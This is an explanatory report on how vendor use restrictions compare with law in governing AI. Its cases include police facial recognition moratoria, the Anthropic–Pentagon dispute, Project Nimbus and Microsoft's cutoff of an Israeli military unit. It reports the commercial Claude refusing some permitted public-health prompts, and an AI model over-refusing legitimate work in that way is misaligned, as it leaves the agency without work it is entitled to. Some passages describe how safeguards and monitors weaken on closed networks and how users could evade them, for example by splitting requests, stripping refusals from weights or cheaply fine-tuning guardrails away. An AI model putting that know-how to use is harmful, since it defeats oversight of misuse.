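# Vendor-Imposed Use Restrictions as a Substitute for Law in Governing AI

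## What is a vendor use restriction, and how does it differ from a law?

A vendor use restriction is a limit that a supplier places on what customers may do with its product. AI suppliers set these limits by refusing to sell, publishing a list of forbidden uses, or writing terms into a licence or contract, often where no legislature has set any limits. Since 2018, these restrictions have shaped police use of facial recognition software in the United States and military use of language models. Companies, officials and campaigners disagree about whether they are a tolerable substitute for law.

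The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, as many as 20 times a day to identify suspects, according to *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (Willamette Week, 2018). On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of the product. The sheriff's office then suspended its use of facial recognition indefinitely, according to *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020). No law had changed, and Amazon's announcement covered only its own product, so it did not stop the sheriff from buying a similar system from NEC, Idemia, Cognitec or another firm that supplied American police.

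Three months later Portland's city council passed an ordinance, *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*. City bureaus, including the police, may not "acquire, evaluate or use" face recognition from any source, whether by purchase, lease or gift, and they may not direct an outside body to run it for them. Small exceptions let staff unlock their own phones, use the face detection built into social media, and find faces in a recording to blur them before release. A Portland detective who wants a face match therefore has no other supplier to try, although a sheriff's deputy a few miles away does.

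### The forms a restriction takes

The bluntest form of vendor restriction is refusing to sell. *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, by the digital rights group Access Now, reports that two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM told Congress in a letter that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. A moratorium is a narrower refusal, in which the supplier announces that it will stop selling a product, or stop selling it to one class of customer, for a stated or open-ended time. Amazon's moratorium applied to police but not to other users, including organisations that use Rekognition to look for missing children.

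Companies that sell language models usually accept customers and limit what they can do through contract terms. A usage policy is the supplier's published list of forbidden uses, which customers accept as part of the contract. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the policy for Anthropic's Claude models forbids using them to incite violence or design weapons. When a supplier hands over the product itself, a licence clause can impose similar limits. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 with a licence that lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the list.

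Large government customers can negotiate their own terms. The US Defense Department (now also calling itself the Department of War) had a looser version of Anthropic's policy than commercial customers did. By January 2026, that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's suit against the department.

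A refusal trained into a model applies whether or not the customer has agreed to it. It is harder to get around than a contract term, which a customer can break and hope that nobody notices. But it also blocks customers who have good reasons to ask, and a disease-control agency will have more such reasons than most customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its resellers and the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission.

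### Restriction and statute side by side

"Statute" here includes the ordinances of a city council.

| | Use restriction | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The supplier, alone or in negotiation with a large customer | An elected legislature, by a recorded vote |
| Whom it binds | Customers who accept the terms; a refusal to sell binds only the supplier, for as long as the supplier chooses | Everyone the text covers within the jurisdiction |
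| Who can enforce it | The supplier | Courts and officials, and private people where the text lets them sue |
| How it changes | The supplier edits a page or issues a statement; a negotiated term needs both parties | A new vote of the legislature or, in some places, of the public |
| Remedy for an injured outsider | Usually none, because the outsider has no contract with the supplier | Depends on the text; in Portland and San Francisco, a suit for a court order |
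| Does it reach rival suppliers? | No | Yes, within the jurisdiction |

San Francisco's ban on face recognition by city departments, passed in May 2019, has a public record of its amendments. In December 2019 the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let departments keep devices with face recognition that can't be deleted, as long as nobody uses that feature. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) amendment names every member who voted. In March 2024 voters changed the same chapter by ballot measure, Proposition E. The San Francisco Administrative Code now lets the police try out other new surveillance technology for a year before they seek approval, but the ban on face recognition stands. Amazon announced its change in a blog post, gave no reason for the timing, and did not answer when reporters asked whether the halt covered federal agencies. If a statute had left that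 question open, a court could have settled it.

The two city laws offer modest remedies. Under Portland's ordinance, a person injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it, declare it unlawful or order the city to comply, but must first give the city written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. The ordinance offers no damages. San Francisco's law works in much the same way but also provides attorney's fees for a plaintiff who wins, which presumably makes it easier to find a lawyer for a case without damages. Amazon's moratorium gave outsiders no claim, so if a sheriff's office had kept using the software, only Amazon could have enforced the moratorium.

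Laws also have limited reach. Portland's ordinance does not bind neighboring governments, so the council told staff to coordinate with the transit agency, Multnomah County and the public schools to keep residents from developing "a false sense of security". Amazon's halt applied to police forces nationwide. A vendor's restriction can thus cover a single product across a large territory, while a city's law covers every product within a small one. A law can also apply beyond the government's own purchases. A second Portland ordinance, now in the city code as *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, bars businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, regardless of who sold it to them.

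When one supplier refuses a use and others do not, some of that use moves to the others. The share that moves is the diversion, and a restriction with high diversion changes little except who makes the sale.

### "Any lawful use", named prohibitions and delivery channels

Contracts between AI companies and governments now often involve a choice between two kinds of term. An "any lawful use" clause ("all lawful uses" in some drafts) lets the customer use the product for anything the law permits. A named prohibition forbids a specific use whether or not the law forbids it. If a statute already bans the conduct, the customer can't lawfully engage in it under either term, so the choice matters only where the law permits the conduct or doesn't address it. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records on millions of citizens and wants a model to turn them into individual profiles. An "any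 lawful use" clause would allow the project, but a named prohibition on mass surveillance would forbid it.

The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Defense Department's use of AI models. The department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself after launch can satisfy it. The department can amend the directive as long as it tells the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

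Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, instructed the department on 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces act within the law, and that an unelected supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email to the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that the company knew from testing where its models fail. The two sides did not agree, and in February 2026 Hegseth ordered a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic, which bars a supplier from certain federal procurements on national security grounds.

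A government can also write a contract clause that overrides a supplier's terms in advance. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, has done so with a clause on language models that is mainly meant to protect government data. Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract, must pass the clause on to subcontractors that build or run the model.

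How well a vendor can enforce a use restriction depends on how the customer gets the model. Someone who uses a consumer app, or an API that lets their own software send requests to the model, is normally using a model on computers that the vendor controls or rents, so the vendor can watch for misuse and close the account. A cloud reseller puts another company between the vendor and the user. On a closed government network, the vendor hands the model over and can no longer see how it is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the Defense Department's prompts or shut down a model once the department has it, and called the limits on military use "purely contractual". With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, even the contract is hard to enforce because the developer may never learn who the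 user is.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who call company restrictions a substitute for law can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest view is that the restriction fills a gap until a law comes. Amazon presented its moratorium on police use of facial recognition this way, hoping that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (DW, *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech*, 2020). Microsoft set no date. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had no plans to sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If no law comes, the supplier must either drop the restriction or extend it indefinitely, as Amazon did in May 2021.

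A restriction may also substitute for a law permanently. The test is then whether the forbidden use becomes rarer and whether people outside the contract get anything like the protection a statute would give them. Anthropic's two named prohibitions don't fit this category well, because the reasons for them may not last. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, which implies that Anthropic could lift the ban if models improved, even if the law stayed the same. The objection to mass surveillance rested partly on a gap in the law that a legislature could fill.

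The third meaning, displacement of law, is a criticism that voluntary limits make a statute less likely or weaker. A legislator who reads that the big suppliers have stopped selling may turn to something else, and a company with its own policy can cite it to argue against a binding one. This effect is hard to test because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the moratorium.

Displacement differs from legal preemption, in which a higher level of law overrides a lower one, as federal law can override state law. Preemption depends on legal text, but both can arise in the same dispute. In 2020 the technology industry was fighting outright bans on facial recognition while some companies asked for federal guidelines. A federal statute setting such guidelines could have overridden Portland's ordinance if Congress had written it to do so. Ángel Díaz, an attorney at the Brennan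 Center for Justice, told Pisani and O'Brien that Congress should act but that local communities should also be able to decide whether they want the technology at all.

### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

- May 2018: Willamette Week reports on the Washington County sheriff's use of Rekognition.
- June 2018: Google publishes AI principles that rule out work on weapons.
- 14 May 2019: San Francisco passes its ban on face recognition by city departments, as Fortune (2019) reported.
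- 8 June 2020: IBM tells Congress that it is leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business.
- 10 June 2020: Amazon announces its one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition.
- 9 September 2020: Portland's council votes unanimously for two ordinances, one for city bureaus and one for private businesses, the City of Portland announced.
- 18 May 2021: Amazon extends its moratorium indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021).
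- January 2024: OpenAI removes a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
- November 2024: Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors.
- February 2025: Google drops its pledge not to work on weapons.
- July 2025: The Defense Department awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts.
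- 27 February 2026: President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directs the supply chain risk designation.
- 26 March 2026: A federal court in California issues a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour.
- July 2026: A Senate committee's approval of rules on military AI makes the news in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).
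- 27 August 2026: The California court holds that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruling 2 to 1 on a separate legal provision, lets the Pentagon's designation stand, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.
- October 2026: Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.
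- 19 October 2026: The General Services Administration's clause on language models takes effect.
- 20 November 2026: With the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will rehear the case.

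## How are use restrictions enforced, and where does enforcement fail?

In the earlier example, an agency wants a language model to build profiles of citizens from lawfully bought location records. A supplier's ban on mass surveillance matters here only if its wording covers the project and it binds the agency, even when two other companies stand between the agency and the supplier. The supplier must also find out about the profiling and be able to stop it. If the supplier has misunderstood what the agency is doing, someone has to hear the agency's complaint. Most of the public evidence on how these steps fail comes from cases involving military and intelligence customers, because their suppliers have had to explain themselves to judges, reporters and their own staff.

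### Wording

An agency's lawyers could argue that sorting records anyone can buy is ordinary data analysis. A supplier that bans "mass surveillance" without defining it has no good reply, but a narrow definition would show the lawyers which practices to avoid.

Licences for downloadable models differ in wording even when they share an aim. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares the harassment clauses of three model families. BLOOM's licence forbids users to defame, disparage or harass others. Meta's policy for its Llama models also covers helping other people to harass, and Google's policy for its Gemma models covers content that "may harm" individuals or groups. A novelist writing a cruel character could comply with BLOOM's clause and arguably breach Gemma's. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses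 and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that without standard clauses, users get confused and the licences lose force. It recommended standard clauses with room for special ones in fields such as medicine.

A more basic problem is that the published terms may not apply. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Google told reporters in 2024 that the ministries using it "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", which forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quoted an Israeli overview of the contract, according to which only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. Google answered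 that it had been very clear about the governing terms and that nothing had changed. Israel's finance ministry declined to release the adjusted terms, calling them confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published ones.

### Resellers and prime contractors

Claude reached the US Defense Department through other companies' platforms, and those companies were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that Anthropic's part in the deployment ended when it gave the model to the department or to a prime contractor. If an office in the department breaks the policy, Anthropic's complaint goes first to a contractor whose business depends on satisfying the department.

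A supplier has to ask someone whether a customer is keeping to its terms, but asking through the contracting chain can be held against it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while speaking to a software vendor that supports the department's work. Michael had already cited the episode in the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, on the grounds that the remark came during active operations and concerned a use that the prime contractor's terms clearly allowed. The court found no explanation of the executive's concern and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

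Restrictions can also be lost before software reaches the customer. Under Nimbus, Israeli agencies can use other firms' software through a marketplace that Google hosts. A contract document on the marketplace rules out restrictions of any kind on those services, including "permitted use" rules. A small software company's own list of forbidden uses would apparently not apply to what it sells there, and neither would Google's. The General Services Administration's clause on language models can have the same effect in the United States.

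### What the supplier can see and stop

The district court's findings describe how safeguards weaken when a model moves onto a government's own network. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the safeguards are reduced to a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

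Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or otherwise examine how it uses the model. Nor can it shut the model down or alter it after delivery. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test themselves before approving.

The table follows the profiling project through each delivery channel. The closed-network row rests on the court's findings about Claude Gov.

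| Delivery channel | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop | How the profiling could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account, the prompts and any uploaded files, as far as its privacy terms let it look | It can block a request or close the account | Staff open new accounts or paste the records in small batches |
| Programming interface | The volume and content of requests, but not the database where the agency assembles the answers | It can block requests or cancel the agency's access | The agency splits the work so that each request looks like routine data cleaning |
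| Cloud reseller | Often only what the reseller passes on; the reseller itself may see billing and storage but promise not to read content | It can press the reseller, which can disable the service unless its own contract forbids that | The agency moves the data to another cloud |
| Closed government network | Nothing about actual use | It can decline to supply the next model or complain to the contractor | The model already delivered keeps working |
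| Downloaded weights | Nothing, often not even who the user is | Nothing by technical means; it can sue if it finds the user | The agency strips out any refusals and carries on |

The Pentagon's objections suggest that a better product would not fix the failure in the closed-network row. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government has since backed away from that claim, because Anthropic has no such access. But any switch that let a supplier halt the profiling of citizens would also let it halt a missile defence system, and anyone who stole the supplier's credentials could do the same. A defence ministry therefore has good reason to refuse such a switch, and the supplier must then rely on the contract or stay out of the market.

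### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, had recommended the site as a first-day target. Maven's AI tools include Claude.

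*Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how its models had been used because it did not have access. Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The article objects that a company which doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone kept to its principle, and that seems right. Amodei could have meant that the military's procedures require a person to approve each strike, which Anthropic might know without seeing any particular case. But then Anthropic would be relying on the customer's word that the procedures were followed.

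The principle itself is also easy to satisfy, because a rule that requires only a human decision is met whether the person studies a target for an hour or for a few seconds. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that at such speeds human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

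Claude may have had little or nothing to do with the choice of target in the alleged US strike on a school in Iran. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg account in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described old satellite imagery and bad intelligence, but also staff who relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. It is not clear why staff expected that.

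Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. It could do this because it maintains the software its customer runs. The firm that builds the application may therefore have more practical influence over use than the firm that builds the model inside it.

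The customer may not know how it used AI either. In reply to questions for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. If that is true, a right to audit the military's records would not have helped Anthropic much, since the records would not show this.

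### Detection

A supplier that hosts its own model can detect misuse more easily than one that doesn't, but detection is still difficult. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out that monitoring means reading material that customers regard as confidential, and that a phishing email can look exactly like an innocent one. Similarly, a request to match two tables by device number looks the same whether it comes from a bus company or an agency building profiles. Developers do catch some misuse. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had found and disrupted covert influence operations on its systems.

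Some restrictions appear in a vendor's terms but are not enforced. Henderson and Lemley found that models whose terms ruled out professional advice would still answer medical, financial and legal questions. Safeguards that did exist were cheap to remove. In research that Henderson and Lemley cite, less than a dollar spent on OpenAI's customisation service produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails. These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence of how strong today's safeguards are. But stronger models do not by themselves close the gap between what a policy lists and what a supplier checks for.

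Developers of downloadable models have almost no tools for detecting violations. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking compliance with licence terms as "severely lacking". Code scanners can find a licensed model inside a piece of software, but they can't tell what the software is for. Methods that mark a model or its output, so that a developer can recognise it later, might help in time. For now, McDuff and colleagues suggest building something like the public forums where open-source programmers report licence violations. Such a forum would work for a misused image generator on a public website but not for a secret profiling database.

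The number of banned accounts is the easiest enforcement figure for a laboratory to publish, but it is a poor measure of how well use restrictions are enforced. It rises when misuse grows, when detection improves, or when one spammer opens a thousand accounts. It leaves out misuse that nobody noticed, as well as misuse on closed networks or with downloaded weights, where there is no account to ban. Judging whether a ban on bulk profiling works would require knowing how much profiling took place and what share of it the supplier found, and suppliers do not know that themselves.

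### Cutting off a customer

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show detection and sanction partly working. In May 2025, after employees complained, Microsoft (2025) announced that its own review and an outside firm's had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and that the ministry's government cloud ran on other providers' systems.

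On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the investigators used Microsoft's own business records and never opened the customer's files. Among other things, they found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith said The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments.

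The company reviewed the same customer twice within five months and found a violation only after journalists told it where to look. A supplier that relies on journalists to find violations will tend to miss those by customers whose staff don't talk to reporters.

The sanction also came late. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* records that Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points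 out that nobody ever examined what was in the files. Microsoft promised tougher checks before it signs contracts with national security agencies, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (2026). Those checks may matter more than the shutdown, since a supplier has the most influence over a customer before the data arrives.

The Nimbus contract reportedly prevents Google and Amazon from doing what Microsoft did. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, republished by The Wire, drew on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents describing a contract that forbids the two companies to restrict Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks their own terms. A company that cut off access would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law,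 infringe copyright or resell the technology. That comes very close to an "any lawful use" clause, with the customer's own legislature deciding what is lawful. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

Israeli officials worried that employees, shareholders or a foreign court might push a supplier to cut off services the state depended on. Any government that moves its records onto a foreign company's servers would want a guarantee against that. In December 2020, before the award, a Google lawyer warned executives by email that Israel would be able to change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

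The full contract is not public, and the companies have not confirmed these terms. Google called Abraham's report another attempt to suggest falsely that something had changed, and Amazon said it does not discuss customers or "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's finance ministry would not disclose the terms but said both companies had accepted "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests. The overview that The Intercept found on Israel's public procurement portal supports the claim that the adjusted terms replace the ordinary ones, but the claim that they ban suspending service depends on the leaked documents.

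### Would a court enforce the terms?

A supplier that cannot cut off a customer's access might sue instead. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) was an early argument that AI licences could set "legally enforceable" limits on behaviour. It offered sample clauses and presented licensing as a complement to legislation. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories carried such licences. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about one in eight of those licences restricted behaviour, while 61.5 per cent were open-source licences without such limits. An earlier study had put the share of restrictive licences above 20 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, restrictive licences have become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the total.

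Henderson and Lemley doubt that many use restrictions would hold up. They argue that a licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If a user breaks the conditions, the permission lapses and the copying becomes infringement. But a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and they may be purely functional, in which case copyright does not protect them. Copyright may not protect the outputs either, and several companies disclaim ownership of them anyway. Without a copyright, the licensor cannot sue for infringement.

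That leaves ordinary contract law, which has further problems. In the United States, federal copyright law can override state contract claims, and courts in some places will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's output online, a stranger who picks it up is not bound by its terms. Henderson and Lemley think that the federal laws on computer intrusion and on breaking copy protection are unlikely to fill the gap.

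The professors say they are of two minds about enforcement, because the same documents that forbid fake intimate images also forbid customers to build competing models, and they would be glad to see the anti-competitive terms fail. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, similarly propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Developers who want judges to take their surveillance clauses seriously have put those clauses in contracts that also contain many self-serving terms.

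When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms with a claim for money or a court order. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anybody can download, came with terms that would prohibit sexual images of people who had not consented. People made such images in large numbers, and the developer sued no one for it. The San Francisco City Attorney did use a California statute on business practices to sue the operators of websites that made these images with modified open models.

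These doubts apply most strongly to downloaded weights and to terms that nobody reads. A prime contractor that signs a negotiated agreement with Anthropic has clearly made a promise, regardless of who owns the weights, but enforcing that promise is harder. Contract damages normally compensate a party for its own losses, and it is difficult to say what Anthropic loses when an agency profiles a million people. Anthropic would also have to prove the breach without having seen any of the prompts.

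### Appeals, and people outside the contract

An ordinary customer who thinks a supplier has closed its account by mistake usually has to appeal to that same supplier. Large customers can negotiate, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when Claude refused some of its prompts. Both processes are too slow for a customer who needs an answer in minutes. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The department's memo called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Both descriptions could be sincere, since Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility, while an officer with an attack under way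 would experience a compulsory phone call as a veto.

Case-by-case approval can work when there is more time. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, outside its normal commercial terms. It approved some requests and refused others, and by its own account it kept significant oversight. Nobody outside Microsoft and the Israeli government can check how well this worked.

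The people in the agency's profiles have no part in any of these procedures. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider, and commercial terms often disclaim that intention. A person who got past that obstacle would still need to know that the profile existed and what the supplier's terms were, and both are likely to be secret when the customer is an intelligence agency.

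Outsiders therefore have to look for a law or public body they can use against the customer or supplier directly. The Abolitionist Law Center, a public interest firm in Pennsylvania, took its complaint about Nimbus to a United Nations special rapporteur, who can publish findings but cannot issue binding orders. When Israeli officials drafted the contract, they were more concerned about Europe, where some laws require companies to identify and address human rights violations in their supply chains. They feared that campaigners would use those laws to sue Google and Amazon and force them to end the business.

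## What did the 2020 facial recognition moratoria change?

Refusing to sell is the easiest restriction for a supplier to enforce, because it has no use to monitor if the police never receive the software. By contrast, Microsoft learned only from a newspaper what an Israeli intelligence unit had stored on its servers. In June 2020, within four days of one another, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a refusal that covered American police. The announcements took away a product that at least one sheriff's office had been using daily, and they drew wide attention to police face matching. They probably had much less effect on police use of the technology as a whole, because Microsoft had no police customers and the specialist firms that supplied American police had made no such commitment.

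### What each company promised

The announcements came during nationwide protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man whom a white police officer killed in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. IBM made the first, in a letter that its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress on 8 June. The letter, reprinted in Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, dealt mostly with police misconduct and job training. Krishna also wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and that it opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He asked for a national dialogue on whether police should use facial recognition at all.

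IBM's withdrawal applied to every customer and had no end date, but the news site Axios reported that IBM would continue to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Krishna did not mention how many of those clients were police forces.

Two days later, Amazon published *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, which was two short paragraphs long and did not define "police". It named three organisations that could keep using Rekognition to help trafficking victims and missing children: Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics.

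Microsoft followed on 11 June, when Brad Smith said in a live interview with the Washington Post that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights". *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) transcribes the interview at length. Smith acknowledged that Microsoft was not already selling the technology to these departments, so he was promising not to start.

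| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology, sold as Rekognition | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers refused | Everyone | Police | Police departments in the United States |
| Exceptions | Support for existing clients, as reported | Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims | None announced |
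| End condition | None | One year | A national law grounded in human rights |

Amazon and Microsoft both tied their moratoria to Congress, but only Microsoft's would continue by default if Congress did nothing. Amazon's would lapse after a year unless the company renewed it, and Amazon hoped that would give lawmakers enough time to act. Microsoft's would last until Congress passed a law that the company considered sufficiently grounded in human rights. IBM's withdrawal did not depend on legislation, although Krishna asked that AI systems used by police be tested for bias, with the results audited and reported.

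Smith doubted that refusals alone would do much good. If responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", Smith said, Black Americans would not be well served. Because Microsoft was itself ceding the market, the argument makes more sense as an appeal to Congress, with the refusal as a way to get attention. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had called on Microsoft a day earlier to speak out. Guariglia welcomed the pledge but wanted the company to end police sales permanently, whatever Congress did.

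Smith's promise also left out some of the customers that worried campaigners most. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* (2020), published a week later, drew on Microsoft's emails with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which the group had obtained through a lawsuit. Between September 2017 and December 2018, Microsoft tried to sell the agency its facial recognition product, ran a pilot and worked on training the agency's staff. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that the agency had not bought the product as of November 2018 because of criticism of the FBI's use of similar technology. Public criticism had thus held up a federal purchase well before any supplier refused to sell. In June 2020 Microsoft, like Amazon, would not confirm that its promise covered federal agencies.

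### The accuracy studies

Campaigners had spent two years pressing Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police, and some of their best evidence came from tests of commercial products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 per cent in one US government collection and 86.2 per cent in another common one), so a program could score well overall while doing badly on darker faces.

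Gender Shades used a more balanced set of photos, the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed in skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess skin cancer risk, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

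Overall, the programs were right between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of the time. For darker-skinned women, however, the error rate was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM. No program had an error rate above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

The pattern held when Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photograph quality explained the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers looked at the South African members alone, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. All of Microsoft's errors in that group involved darker-skinned women.

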